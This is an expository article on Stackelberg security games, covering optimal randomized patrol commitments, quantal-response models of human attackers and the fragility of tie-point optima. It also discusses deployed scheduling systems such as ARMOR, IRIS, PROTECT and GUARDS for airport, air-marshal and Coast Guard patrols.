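# What deployed security games reveal about optimizing policies against models of human responses

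## How a security game works

A security game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what someone else decides. One party must protect a set of places with too few guards to cover them all. The other party wants to strike one of those places and can watch the guards before choosing which. Police forces, coast guards and park services have used software built on this model to plan patrols. The software predicts where an attacker would strike under each patrol policy the police could adopt, then selects the policy with the best predicted result for the police.

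Suppose one guard has to protect two doors. If the guard stands at the front door every night, anyone who watches for a week will learn that the back door is unguarded. A more elaborate fixed schedule only takes longer to learn, so the guard's position has to be random, with the right probability for each door. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes the flaws in three simple ways to randomize. People who write random schedules by hand slip into patterns. Giving every place the same chance of a guard wastes guards on places that few attackers want. Weighting each place by its value is better, but it ignores that an attacker who learns the weights will change plans. The probabilities therefore have to be based on a model of how the attacker will respond to them.

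### The parts of the model

In a security game, the defender is the leader, the party that commits to a policy first. The follower, who observes that policy and responds, is an attacker or, in other settings, a fare evader or a poacher. A mixed strategy is a policy of choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities, such as guarding the front door on 60% of nights and the back door on 40%. A pure strategy has no randomness.

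*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that committing means the leader cannot back out afterwards and the follower sees the commitment before acting. With a mixed strategy, the follower sees the probabilities but not the draw, so the attacker knows about the 60% but can't tell where the guard is tonight. If the attacker could see the guard's position, they would walk to the other door, and randomizing would gain the defender nothing.

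A mixed strategy quickly becomes too long to write out in full. There are 56 ways to post three guards among eight targets, and about 17 trillion ways to post ten guards among 100. *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives the second figure to show why older methods could not handle games that large. Security games avoid this problem by assuming that the result of an attack depends only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a guard is there, not on where the other guards are. Only the coverage probability of each target then matters, meaning the chance that a guard is there at a given time. In an example from *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011), one patrol covers targets 1 and 2, another covers targets 2 and 3, and the defender runs each of them half the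 time. The coverage probabilities are 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

The payoff structure is the set of rewards and penalties at every target. Each target has four numbers: the attacker's and defender's payoffs with a guard present, and their payoffs without one. The only restriction is that a guard's presence always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. One side's gain need not equal the other's loss. For instance, an attacker may value a target for propaganda even if the defender would lose little there.

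If a target has coverage probability c, the expected values of an attack on it are weighted averages:

Attacker's expected value = c × (attacker's penalty) + (1 − c) × (attacker's reward)

Defender's expected value = c × (defender's reward) + (1 − c) × (defender's penalty)

The follower's best response is the action with the highest expected value, given the leader's policy. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the two sides need different information. An attacker can find the best response from the coverage probabilities and their own payoffs. The defender must also know the attacker's payoffs to predict the attacker's choice.

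### A game with two targets

In a simple example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. The attacker gains 5 from attacking A if it is unguarded and 3 from attacking B if it is unguarded, but loses 1 from attacking a guarded target. The defender loses 10 if an attack on A succeeds and 2 if an attack on B succeeds, and gains 1 for catching the attacker at either target. If the coverage probability of A is x, the coverage probability of B is 1 − x.

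The attacker's expected payoff is −x + 5(1 − x) = 5 − 6x from striking A and −(1 − x) + 3x = 4x − 1 from striking B. The defender's expected payoff is x − 10(1 − x) = 11x − 10 if the attacker strikes A and (1 − x) − 2x = 1 − 3x if the attacker strikes B.

| Coverage of A | Attacker's value at A | Attacker's value at B | Best response | Defender's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −1 | A | −10 |
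| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | A | −4.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | tie | −0.8 at B, −3.4 at A |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 | B | −1.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | B | −2 |

Choosing the guard's position by coin toss gives the defender an expected payoff of −4.5, which is worse than always keeping the guard at A. Randomizing helps in this game only when the proportions lead the attacker to choose a target where the defender has less to lose.

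Conitzer describes a method for finding the best proportions. It takes the follower's actions one at a time and finds the leader's best policy among those that make that action a best response. Striking A is a best response when 5 − 6x is at least 4x − 1, which means x is 0.6 or less. The defender's result in that range, 11x − 10, improves as x rises, so the best choice is x = 0.6, with a result of −3.4. Striking B is a best response when x is 0.6 or more. The defender's result in that range, 1 − 3x, gets worse as x rises, so the best choice is again x = 0.6, but with a result of −0.8. Since −0.8 is higher than −3.4, the solution is to cover A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and to expect an attack on B.

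Both calculations give the same leader policy. It is an indifference point, meaning that two or more of the follower's actions have exactly equal expected value. The attacker expects 1.4 from either target and so has no reason to prefer one, but the defender cares a good deal which one is attacked.

The usual way to settle this is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. *Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, defines it by three conditions: the defender cannot do better with any other policy, the attacker cannot do better with any other target, and the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. There is a decent argument for the last condition, although it looks optimistic. Suppose that indifferent attackers always chose A. The defender would then choose coverage slightly above 0.6. Coverage of 0.61 gives −0.83 and coverage of 0.601 gives −0.803, so the defender can always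 improve by moving closer to 0.6, and no policy is best. The favourable tie-break gives the problem a definite answer, and a defender who distrusts it can shift slightly more coverage to A so that the attacker strictly prefers B.

A defender could also avoid forecasting the attacker's choice by using the maximin policy, which gives the defender the best worst-case result. Here that policy makes the two attacks equally bad for the defender, so 11x − 10 = 1 − 3x. This gives an x of about 0.79 and a result of about −1.36 at either target. Correctly forecasting the attacker's choice is therefore worth about 0.56 to this defender.

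### From duopoly to airport patrols

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published the leader-follower model in 1934, long before its use in security. He used it to analyse a market with two firms, in which one firm fixes its output before the other and profits from going first. In 2006 the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm examined how to compute the best strategy to commit to, including the best mixed strategy. The computation is fast when there is a single known type of follower, but the problem is NP-hard when there are several possible types, each with its own payoffs, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a scheduler based on these games in August 2007.

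### People who sometimes choose the worse option

That scheduler assumed an attacker who always finds the best response. Quantal response relaxes the assumption: people choose better options more often, but not always. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, write the probability that the attacker strikes target i as

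q(i) = exp(λ·U(i)) / Σ exp(λ·U(k))

where U(i) is the attacker's expected value at target i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over all the targets k. The parameter λ sets how sharply people favour the best option.

The table row with coverage of 0.7 shows what λ does. At that coverage, B is worth 1.8 to the attacker and A is worth 0.8. When λ is zero, the payoffs have no influence, and the attacker picks each target half the time. When λ is 1, the attacker makes the mistake of striking A about 27% of the time, and when λ is 2, about 12%. As λ goes to infinity, the mistakes disappear and quantal response becomes best response. The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If the same payoffs are given in cents instead of dollars, λ must be a hundred times smaller to describe the same behaviour.

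The formula comes from psychology. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to Thurstone and Luce, who worked on experiments in which people compared the intensity of two lights or two sounds. People picked the stronger one, with some randomness when the difference was small. The economic version replaces intensity with expected value, so people often make mistakes that lose them a little and rarely make mistakes that lose them a lot. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) brought the idea into game theory in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, where every player chooses noisily and expects the others to do the same. In security games, only the attacker's choice is noisy. Yang and colleagues left the defender's choice free of noise because the defender has a computer to find the optimum and could only lose by adding errors to it.

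Under quantal response, the defender's best policy in the two-target game depends on the λ the defender assumes. When A is covered with probability 0.6, the two targets are worth the same to the attacker, so attacks split evenly at any finite λ. The defender's expected result is then −2.1, far below the −0.8 calculated for the equilibrium. A defender who expects λ to be 1 does best by covering A with a probability of about 0.76, for an expected result of about −1.34. At λ = 5, the best coverage of A is about 0.67. At λ = 0, where the attacker ignores the payoffs, the guard should stay at A all the time.

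### A policy at the edge of a prediction

The defender wants the attacker to choose B, and wants as much coverage there as possible. But moving coverage from A to B makes A more attractive, and the attacker will switch once A looks better. The optimization therefore moves coverage to B only until the attacker is indifferent between the two targets, which is why the equilibrium is a tie.

Raising coverage of A slightly above the point where the attacker is indifferent helps less than the tie-breaking argument suggests. At coverage of 0.61 the attacker strictly prefers B, but only by 1.44 to 1.34. An attacker who strikes A anyway gives up 0.10 and lowers the defender's payoff by 2.46. The same loss can occur without any mistake by the attacker. If an unguarded A is worth 5.5 to the attacker and the defender has estimated 5, striking A is the best response at 0.61, and the defender gets −3.29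 instead of the predicted −0.83.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that the problem in the example is general. They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if, at the leader's chosen policy, the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's optimal policy is unique and either pure or unstable. The exceptions they note are zero-sum games, where the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, so attacks on two targets of equal value to the attacker harm the defender equally.

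The theorem does not strictly apply to security games. It assumes that every entry in the payoff table is drawn independently, but a security game with three or more targets repeats the same entries many times, because guards at other targets don't affect the payoff. The reasoning still applies, since an optimum at a tie between targets that the defender values differently is unstable by definition. Bulinski and colleagues caution against relying on favourable tie-breaking in security games whenever the recommended policy is mixed, and a defender who has too few guards and faces a watchful attacker will usually want a mixed policy.

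Model error is the difference between how the leader's model predicts followers will respond and how they actually respond. In the two-target game, small model errors reduce the defender's payoff by several times what a correct forecast would have gained over maximin. Whether that happens outside a worked example depends on how people choose, how well an attacker can observe a patrol, and how accurate the defender's payoff estimates are. These are empirical matters, so the evidence has to show how a policy that is optimal against predicted responses performs when people respond differently.

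## What theory says commitment is worth

The value of commitment is the defender's payoff with commitment minus its payoff without it. Theorists usually model the case without commitment as a game in which both sides choose at the same time, so the attacker cannot observe a patrol policy before choosing. The standard solution of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that are best responses to each other.

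In the equilibrium of the two-target game, both sides have to randomize. If the attacker were certain to strike B, the defender would keep the guard at B, the attacker would then do better at A, and the guard would have to move again. Each side is willing to randomize only when its two options are equally good. For the attacker, that happens when the defender covers A with probability 0.6. For the defender, if the attacker strikes A with probability a, guarding A is worth a − 2(1 − a) and guarding B is worth −10a + (1 − a). These are equal when a is 3/14, or about 21%.

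The defender's expected payoff is then (3/14)(−3.4) + (11/14)(−0.8), or about −1.36, compared with −0.8 for a defender who commits. Coverage of A is 0.6 in both cases, so the entire gain of 0.56 comes from how the attacker resolves a tie. Without commitment, the attacker chooses A, where attacks do the most damage, 3 times in 14, while in theory an attacker facing a committed defender always chooses B.

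The defender does not have to rely on the attacker's goodwill for this, because shifting coverage slightly towards A secures almost the whole gain against a perfect optimizer. Each percentage point shifted reduces the defender's payoff by only 0.03.

The same tilt does not help a defender who has not committed to it. An attacker who cannot see it has no reason to respond to it, and an attacker who only hears about it has good reason to doubt it, because once an attack on B is certain, the defender would rather have the guard at B, for a payoff of 1 instead of −0.83. Conitzer makes the general point that an announcement changes nothing when the leader is free to back out, because the leader will back out and the follower expects it. A committed defender has to keep the guard at A on most nights even while expecting the attack at B.

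### Why committing to a mixture does not hurt

In other games, commitment changes the leader's policy as well as the follower's response. In Conitzer's example, the leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so if both players move at once, the follower expects Up and picks Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to Down, Right becomes the follower's best response and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to play Down with a probability just over one half, which keeps the follower at Right and raises the leader's expected payoff to almost 2.5.

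Committing to a single action can backfire, as it would for someone who announced "rock" before a round of rock-paper-scissors, but committing to play each option a third of the time does no harm. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved more generally that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium. The argument is short if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. If the leader commits to their equilibrium policy, every action the follower used in the equilibrium is still a best response. The follower then takes the one that is best for the leader, so the leader gets at least the average over all of them, which is the leader's equilibrium payoff. In the two-target game, the leader gets −0.8 by committing to this policy, compared with a weighted average of −0.8 and −3.4 in equilibrium.

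The result also holds when the follower doesn't break ties in the leader's favor. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), von Stengel and Zamir showed that the leader's possible payoffs then form an interval that is at least as good as the set of Nash payoffs. In generic games, which have no special coincidences among the payoffs, the interval is a single number. They also extended the comparison to correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately advises each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice. Conitzer gives a simple argument for this part. The leader's best correlated equilibrium maximizes the leader's payoff under two sets of constraints, one ensuring that the follower is willing to take the advice and the other ensuring the same for the leader. A leader who can commit faces only the first set, so the maximum payoff is at least as high.

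The leader's best payoff is that single number under both friendly and hostile tie-breaking, because a leader can approach it through smaller and smaller tilts. Bulinski and colleagues prove that mixed optimal commitments are generically unstable, but they point out that this instability concerns the policy that attains the payoff exactly, not the payoff itself. Defenders have to carry out a policy, so the instability matters more to them than the payoff being the same under both tie-breaking rules.

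None of this applies to zero-sum games, where commitment neither helps nor hurts. Commitment is valuable in the two-target game because the two sides' interests partly overlap. The attacker is content with B, and losing B hurts the defender less than losing the other target.

### When the attacker may not be watching

A defender often cannot tell whether an attacker has studied the patrols, since surveillance is costly and some guards work undercover. This would be a dilemma in Conitzer's game, where the best strategy is Up if the players move simultaneously but a near-even mixture if the first player commits. In the two-target game, the defender should choose coverage of 0.6 either way. Korzhyk and colleagues worked out when the same strategy works in both cases for security games.

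They first proved that the defender's Nash policies in a security game are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff, so the defender's own payoffs don't affect which policies qualify. In the two-target game, coverage of 0.6 does this and holds the attacker to 1.4. They then showed that the best commitment also minimizes this payoff, provided that any patrol able to cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. If a commitment left the attacker with more than the minimum, the defender could raise coverage at all of the attacker's favourite targets together, by just enough to keep them favourites. The defender would then do better wherever the attack came, so the original commitment was not the best one. The proof needs the condition on patrols because the defender has to be able to adjust each target's coverage separately.

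Korzhyk and colleagues also give a game in which the condition fails. One guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The attacker cares only about the first pair, and the defender would much rather see an attack on target 1 than on target 2. The defender's best commitment is to cover each pair half the time, which gives a payoff of 9.5. Any more coverage of the first pair would make the attacker switch to target 2. In simultaneous play, the defender gains nothing by covering the second pair, which nobody will attack, so the guard always covers the first. The attacker then strikes target 2, and the defender's payoff is −2.

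Airport checkpoints and dog patrols meet the condition because each team covers one place at a time, but air marshals do not because they have to fly complete tours. In principle, a marshal could leave one leg uncovered by flying it as an ordinary passenger, but the marshal would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking on that leg, and attackers would have to believe it. In simulations by Korzhyk and colleagues, the best commitment was almost always a Nash policy even when the condition did not hold.

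Commitment mattered much more when the attacker could strike several targets at once. At a target where an attack is a disaster whether or not a guard is present, visible coverage is worth having because it keeps the attacker away. If the attacker can't see the coverage, it deters nobody, and the guard is more useful at another target that the attacker will also hit.

For games that meet the condition and have one attack, Korzhyk and colleagues conclude that the defender can safely use the Stackelberg policy without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The policy is safe in the narrow sense that coverage of 0.6 is a best response to an attacker who strikes A exactly 3 times in 14. That attacker is indifferent between the targets, so they have no reason of their own to choose that frequency, and they would need to know the defender's payoffs to calculate it. If the attacker instead ignores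 the patrols and always strikes A, the richer target, the defender gets −3.4.

### What a tie costs against imperfect followers

At coverage of 0.6, the defender gets −2.1 against quantal responders however carefully they choose, because the options are tied and λ affects choices only when options differ in value. Even people who would almost never make an error that lost them a tenth of a point still choose A half the time.

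Moving away from the tie helps, by an amount that depends on λ. The table gives the defender's expected payoff under four policies.

| Coverage of A | Perfect optimizer | Quantal response, λ = 5 | Quantal response, λ = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.80 | −2.10 | −2.10 | −3.40 |
| 0.61 | −0.83 | −1.76 | −2.00 | −3.29 |
| 0.70 | −1.10 | −1.11 | −1.42 | −2.30 |
| 0.79 (maximin) | −1.36 | −1.36 | −1.36 | −1.36 |

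The one-point tilt was enough against a perfect optimizer but gains little against anyone else. A ten-point tilt gives up 0.30 against a perfect optimizer and barely more when λ is 5. When λ is 1, even the ten-point tilt does slightly worse than the maximin policy.

The maximin policy gives the defender −1.36, the same as the Nash equilibrium, because an attacker who strikes A 3 times in 14 holds the defender to −1.36 at every level of coverage. The maximin policy guarantees this payoff against any attacker, whereas the Nash policy yields it only if the attacker mixes in that proportion. The defender can also work out the maximin policy without knowing the attacker's payoffs.

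Any policy that covers A with a probability below 0.79 beats maximin if fewer than 3 in 14 attacks (about 21%) fall on A, and loses to it if more do. A defender who chooses such a policy is relying on a prediction that people will attack A less often than that. At the indifference point, quantal responders attack it 50% of the time.

Not every tie is this dangerous. In another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the attacker values three targets equally, and the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 from catching the attacker there and nothing from a missed attack. The best commitment covers each target a third of the time. The defender's expected payoff is then 1 if ties go the defender's way, about 0.67 if the attacker picks at random, and 0.33 in the worst case. The maximin policy yields about 0.55 whichever target is attacked, so commitment does better here even when the attacker picks at random.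 How much the defender loses from an unfavorable tie depends on how much the defender's payoffs differ across the tied targets.

### A noisy view of the leader

So far the follower has either seen the policy perfectly or not at all. In *Commitment and observability in games* (1995), the economist Kyle Bagwell separated two assumptions that models of commitment usually make together: that one side moves first, and that the other side sees the move without error. He found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage.

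Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, built a small version of the game for an experiment, and its numbers make the argument easier to follow. The leader chooses S or C, and then the follower also chooses S or C. The leader's payoff is again listed first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

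The follower wants to match the leader, and the leader prefers C whatever the follower does. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 4.80. If the follower can't see it, both play C and the leader gets 3.20.

Now suppose the follower's signal is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader chose S will treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader can then switch to C and collect 6.40. The follower foresees this and so cannot remain certain that the leader chose S. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is for both to play C, as if the follower had seen nothing. The same is true if the signal is wrong once in a million times.

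van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies. Let the leader play S 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. A signal of C is now equally likely to be an error or the truth, so the follower can no longer dismiss it. In equilibrium the follower always plays S after a signal of S, and plays S about 49% of the time after a signal of C. That is enough of a threat to keep the leader at S almost always, and the leader expects about 4.78. With a signal that is wrong 10% of the time, the corresponding equilibrium still pays the leader 4.60. As the noise disappears, the outcome approaches the one with perfect observation.

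The advantage can therefore survive, but it isn't guaranteed, because the game has a third equilibrium, also mixed, that stays close to the outcome without commitment. Van Damme and Hurkens used a theory of equilibrium selection to argue for the favourable equilibrium, and experienced players in Huck and Müller's experiment ended up near it. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that favourable equilibria are not limited to this example. In generic games with any number of leaders and followers, when the noise is small, there is always an equilibrium close to at least one of the outcomes under perfect observation.

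The same problem arises in Stackelberg's duopoly. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) revisits a result by Maggi about two firms that choose quantities, where the second firm sees the first one's output with noise. In every pure-strategy equilibrium, the first firm produces what it would have produced if both had chosen at the same time.

A small cost of observing the leader can undermine commitment as much as noise does. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard games, a leader whose follower must pay even a little to observe is no better off than if observation were impossible. A follower who already knows what the leader will do in equilibrium has no reason to pay to confirm it, and without that check the leader has no reason to keep the commitment. But commitment regains its value, according to the same paper, if players choose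 by quantal response instead of reasoning perfectly.

### Past patrols in place of probabilities

The designers of patrol software had practical reasons to assume that attackers would watch the patrols. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues explained in *Security Applications* (2009) that terrorist groups carry out extensive surveillance and plan over long periods. But surveillance shows attackers only where the guards have been, not the probabilities used to assign them.

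*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) assumes a follower who does not know the leader's payoffs and relies on the leader's past actions. The leader draws an action from the same mixed strategy N times. The follower takes the observed frequencies as an estimate of that strategy and plays a best response to them. In Bagwell's problem, the follower gets only one noisy signal but knows the leader's payoffs, and can use them to reason about what the leader must have done.

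Suppose the defender in the two-target game covers A with probability 0.6 and the attacker watches for 100 nights. The attacker strikes A if the guard was there on fewer than 60 nights, and B if the guard was at A on more than 60. Each happens a little under half the time. Watching for longer makes the attacker's estimate more accurate, but it still falls on the wrong side of 0.6 about half the time. The defender's payoff therefore tends to −2.1, even though the attacker always chooses the target that looks better.

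Muthukumar and Sahai proved the general version for games in which the leader has two actions. If the optimal commitment is mixed and the leader's payoff jumps at that point, as it does here from −0.8 to −3.4, the leader's shortfall from the Stackelberg payoff does not vanish as N grows. The gap closes only if the follower knows the policy exactly. Zero-sum games have no such jump, and the follower's errors can only help the leader. In one of their zero-sum examples, the leader's expected payoff is 0.75 against a follower who has seen a single action and 0.5 against one who knows the policy.

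The remedy is again a tilt, but it has to be large enough for the attacker to detect. After 100 nights, the attacker's estimate is typically off by about five percentage points, so a one-point tilt, to coverage of 0.61, is too small. The attacker still sees fewer than 60 guarded nights about 38% of the time, and the defender gets roughly −1.76. The attacker would have to watch for about 10,000 nights, or 27 years, for that chance to fall to 2%. With coverage of 0.7, the chance is about 1% after only 100 nights, and the defender gets about −1.1.

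Muthukumar and Sahai turned this trade-off into a rule. The leader moves from the Stackelberg policy into the region where the desired response is strictly best for the follower. The distance moved shrinks as N grows, but more slowly than the follower's estimation error. The leader's payoff then approaches the Stackelberg payoff at a rate close to 1/√N. The guarantee requires more observations than there are targets, and it weakens when the region is narrow, because moving away from one boundary brings the leader closer to another. In simulated games with one guard, five targets and random payoffs, the unmodified Stackelberg policy did badly on average, and the adjusted policy did much better even when N was very large.

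Muthukumar and Sahai showed that any gain a leader can make over the Stackelberg payoff by confusing the follower shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, whatever policy the leader chooses.

### What the theorems assume about people

The theorem that commitment does not hurt the leader assumes that the follower sees the policy exactly, believes the leader will keep to it, and takes the best option however small its advantage. To find the best commitment, the leader must also know the follower's payoffs, which the follower may have reason to misrepresent. The assumption about belief is a strong one because a leader may be able to depart from its policy. Pita and colleagues note that the Los Angeles airport police can change the schedules their software produces, and that such changes can alter the outcome of the game, although the police rarely make them.

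Korzhyk and colleagues don't need the attacker to observe the defender's policy, but they have to assume more about how the attacker reasons. Their attacker knows the defender's payoffs and randomizes between equally good targets in exactly the proportions that keep the defender's policy optimal. Bagwell's assumption is more extreme, because his follower is so confident in the equilibrium that contrary evidence has no effect. Few people are likely to reason that way, so his result is less of a concern for real patrols than it first appears.

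Limited rationality can therefore work for or against the leader. A visible patrol influences people who respond to what they see without first asking whether a rational leader would have sent it, but it would lose that influence in Bagwell's equilibrium. The same people may not notice a difference of 0.10 between two targets, and a defender who has shifted coverage by one percentage point needs them to act on that difference every time.

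## Systems deployed against rare attacks

To use a security game, someone has to fill in the payoffs, choose a model of the attacker and persuade guards to follow the resulting policy. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California did this for the police at Los Angeles International Airport, and then for the Federal Air Marshal Service, the Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Terrorists attack the places these agencies protect so rarely that the group had no useful record of attackers' choices and could not count attacks afterwards to see whether the patrols worked.

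### From payoffs to a roster

ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) scheduled vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the Los Angeles airport and patrols by bomb-sniffing dogs in its eight terminals. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the police had previously run one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and rotated through the roads in a fixed order.

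The airport's experts supplied the payoffs. For a checkpoint, these depended on how likely officers were to intercept an attacker in that road's traffic, how much damage an attack through that road could do, and how capable the attacker was. Jain and colleagues turned the experts' confidential formulas into payoffs for every combination of conditions, so officers did not have to enter values by hand each day. The experts also estimated the attacker's payoffs, based on intelligence.

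ARMOR could model several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs, and assumed that every type optimized perfectly. For example, the police might assign a 20% chance to a well-financed terrorist and 80% to an amateur. The software looked for the policy with the best average result over the types.

*Game Theory and Security* (Tambe, 2022), a set of lecture slides, shows how the software schedules dog patrols. An officer enters the number of dog teams available and the days to schedule, and the software builds a separate game for each hour. In the example payoff table, if the first target is attacked while a dog team is there, the defender gets 2 and the attacker gets −1. If no team is there, the defender gets −3 and the attacker gets 3.

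The software calculates how often to use each of the 56 possible placements of three teams. In Tambe's example, teams go to terminals 2, 5 and 6 at 8 a.m. with probability 0.17, and to terminals 3, 5 and 7 with probability 0.33. Both placements include terminal 5, so a team is there with probability at least 0.5. The software then draws one placement for each hour and enters it in a spreadsheet with hours as rows and terminals as columns. On the roster for July 28, teams 1, 3 and 5 patrol at 8 a.m., and teams 1, 2 and 4 at 9 a.m.

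Officers reacted badly to an early version that dictated the dog patrols in fine detail. They preferred schedules that left them room to respond to events.

### Ten thousand payoffs from 114 answers

IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) assigned air marshals to international flights in a pilot that began in October 2009. The air marshal service supplied its flights, the number and location of its marshals, and the rules for a legal tour, such as the time a marshal needs between flights. A test on one week of real data included 2,571 flights. Specifying four payoffs for each would have required 10,284 numbers. Instead, Jain and colleagues asked officials to rate attributes of flights, and a confidential formula combined the ratings into a value for each flight. This method required 114 numbers regardless of how many flights there were.

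The shortcut also means that if officials misjudge an attribute, the payoffs are wrong for every flight that has it, rather than for a single flight. The schedule will then favour or neglect all of those flights together. Officials could correct individual flights by hand but rarely needed to.

IRIS again modeled the attacker as a perfect optimizer. The difficulty was the number of possible schedules, which Tambe puts at about 10⁴¹ for 1,000 flights and 20 marshals. The algorithm starts with a few complete schedules, adds the schedule that most improves the defender's result, and repeats until no addition helps. The best policy needs only a small fraction of the schedules, so the algorithm can finish without listing the rest. The output assigned marshals to flights in the format the service's existing systems used.

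### Choosing λ for the port of Boston

PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism) scheduled Coast Guard boat patrols in Boston from April 2011 and later in New York. A schedule gave each patrol's start time, the sites to visit and what the crew should do at each one. The designers took the site values from the Coast Guard's Maritime Security Risk Analysis Model. *Coast Guard* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, describes this model as the service's main way of assessing security risks.

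PROTECT was the first of these systems to stop assuming that attackers optimize perfectly. Tambe and colleagues call the limited rationality of human attackers a fundamental problem for their methods, and volunteers in laboratory games had behaved more like quantal responders than perfect optimizers. A boat schedule that relied on attackers noticing small differences between sites would have been fragile in the same way as the tie in the two-target game.

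Quantal response needs a value of λ, and the Coast Guard had no series of attacks on Boston from which to estimate it. With Boston's payoffs, the model predicted nearly uniform attacks across the sites when λ was 0.5 and nearly all attacks on one site when λ was 4. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour advised allowing for a broad range, so the designers considered values from 0.5 to 4. They chose 1.5 because the policy it produced had the best average result over that range.

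The chosen λ is therefore a hedge, not a measurement of how terrorists decide. The two-target game shows why a hedge makes sense. A defender who prepares for a λ of 5 covers A with probability 0.67 and gets −1.55 if λ is actually 1, which is worse than the −1.36 that the maximin policy guarantees. A defender who prepares for a λ of 1, a more careless attacker, covers A with probability 0.76 and gets −1.28 if λ is actually 5, which is still better than maximin. Both defenders lose about 0.2 compared with a correct guess. The value 1.5 also depends on the scale of Boston's payoffs, so another port could not simply copy it.

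### Hundreds of activities at hundreds of airports

GUARDS (Game-theoretic Unpredictable and Randomly Deployed Security) was built for the TSA, which protects more than 400 airports. Every passenger goes through screening, but the TSA also has hundreds of other security activities and cannot run them all at once. The game therefore had to cover which activities to run and where, as well as many kinds of threat. It kept the leader-follower model used in ARMOR and IRIS.

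Staff at many airports would have to use the same program, GUARDS. Pita and colleagues reported tests at Pittsburgh and Los Angeles in 2009. In 2012 Tambe and colleagues wrote that GUARDS was still being evaluated at an undisclosed airport and would be used nationally if the trial succeeded.

### When staff change the schedule

Officers using ARMOR could force a checkpoint (when the governor was flying, for instance), forbid one, or require at least one in a given period. They could also edit the finished schedule, and the software warned them when their constraints produced a checkpoint it would otherwise rarely have chosen. Air marshal officials could change the value of a flight, reassign marshals or draw a new schedule from the same probabilities.

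The airport police rarely used these powers, but Pita and colleagues considered them important for getting the police to accept the software. Taylor and colleagues took the lack of changes as a sign that officers trusted the schedules. Officers may equally have had no way to tell whether a change would help, since it is hard to see from a random schedule why a team is in one terminal rather than another.

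Overrides change the policy that an attacker sees. Suppose the defender in the two-target game plans to cover A with probability 0.61, but officers move the guard from A to B on two nights in every hundred. Coverage of A falls to 0.59, A becomes the attacker's best response, and the defender's expected payoff drops from −0.83 to −3.51. Tambe and colleagues warn that user constraints can lead to poor schedules because users cannot see how much each constraint worsens the schedule. The software has no information about which constraints users would relax.

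Redrawing schedules can also distort the policy. The old checkpoint schedules in Los Angeles never used the same road on two consecutive days, although a random schedule sometimes would. If officials redraw whenever a schedule contains a repeat, they bring back the pattern the software was meant to remove.

### Scoring a patrol without an attack

Taylor and colleagues consider it impractical at best and unethical at worst to test the software by turning it on and off and comparing the results. Jain and colleagues add a problem specific to these games. If attackers respond to what they have observed over months, they will behave differently under a policy that keeps changing than under one that stays in place.

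Taylor and colleagues therefore propose combining several weaker tests. Their framework lists what an evaluator would want to know, such as how many attacks security stopped, how many it deterred, how much an attack cost to plan and how much damage it would do. It also compares the available tests by type, accuracy and cost. Mathematical analysis is cheap and precise, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions. A "red team" that tries to get past the real defences needs fewer assumptions, but it is expensive, hard to repeat and possibly dangerous. Evaluators generally cannot measure deterrence directly, because they would have to count attacks that did not happen.

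ARMOR did well in mathematical tests. Jain and colleagues used the airport's own game models to compare it with a schedule that sent dog teams to every terminal equally often. Averaged over four games, the police's expected payoff was −1.47 with six teams on the uniform schedule, 1.11 with three teams on ARMOR's schedule, and 4.41 with six teams on ARMOR's schedule. For the air marshals, a uniform schedule achieved 81% of IRIS's payoff in the largest region tested, although the payoffs and the numbers of marshals were invented.

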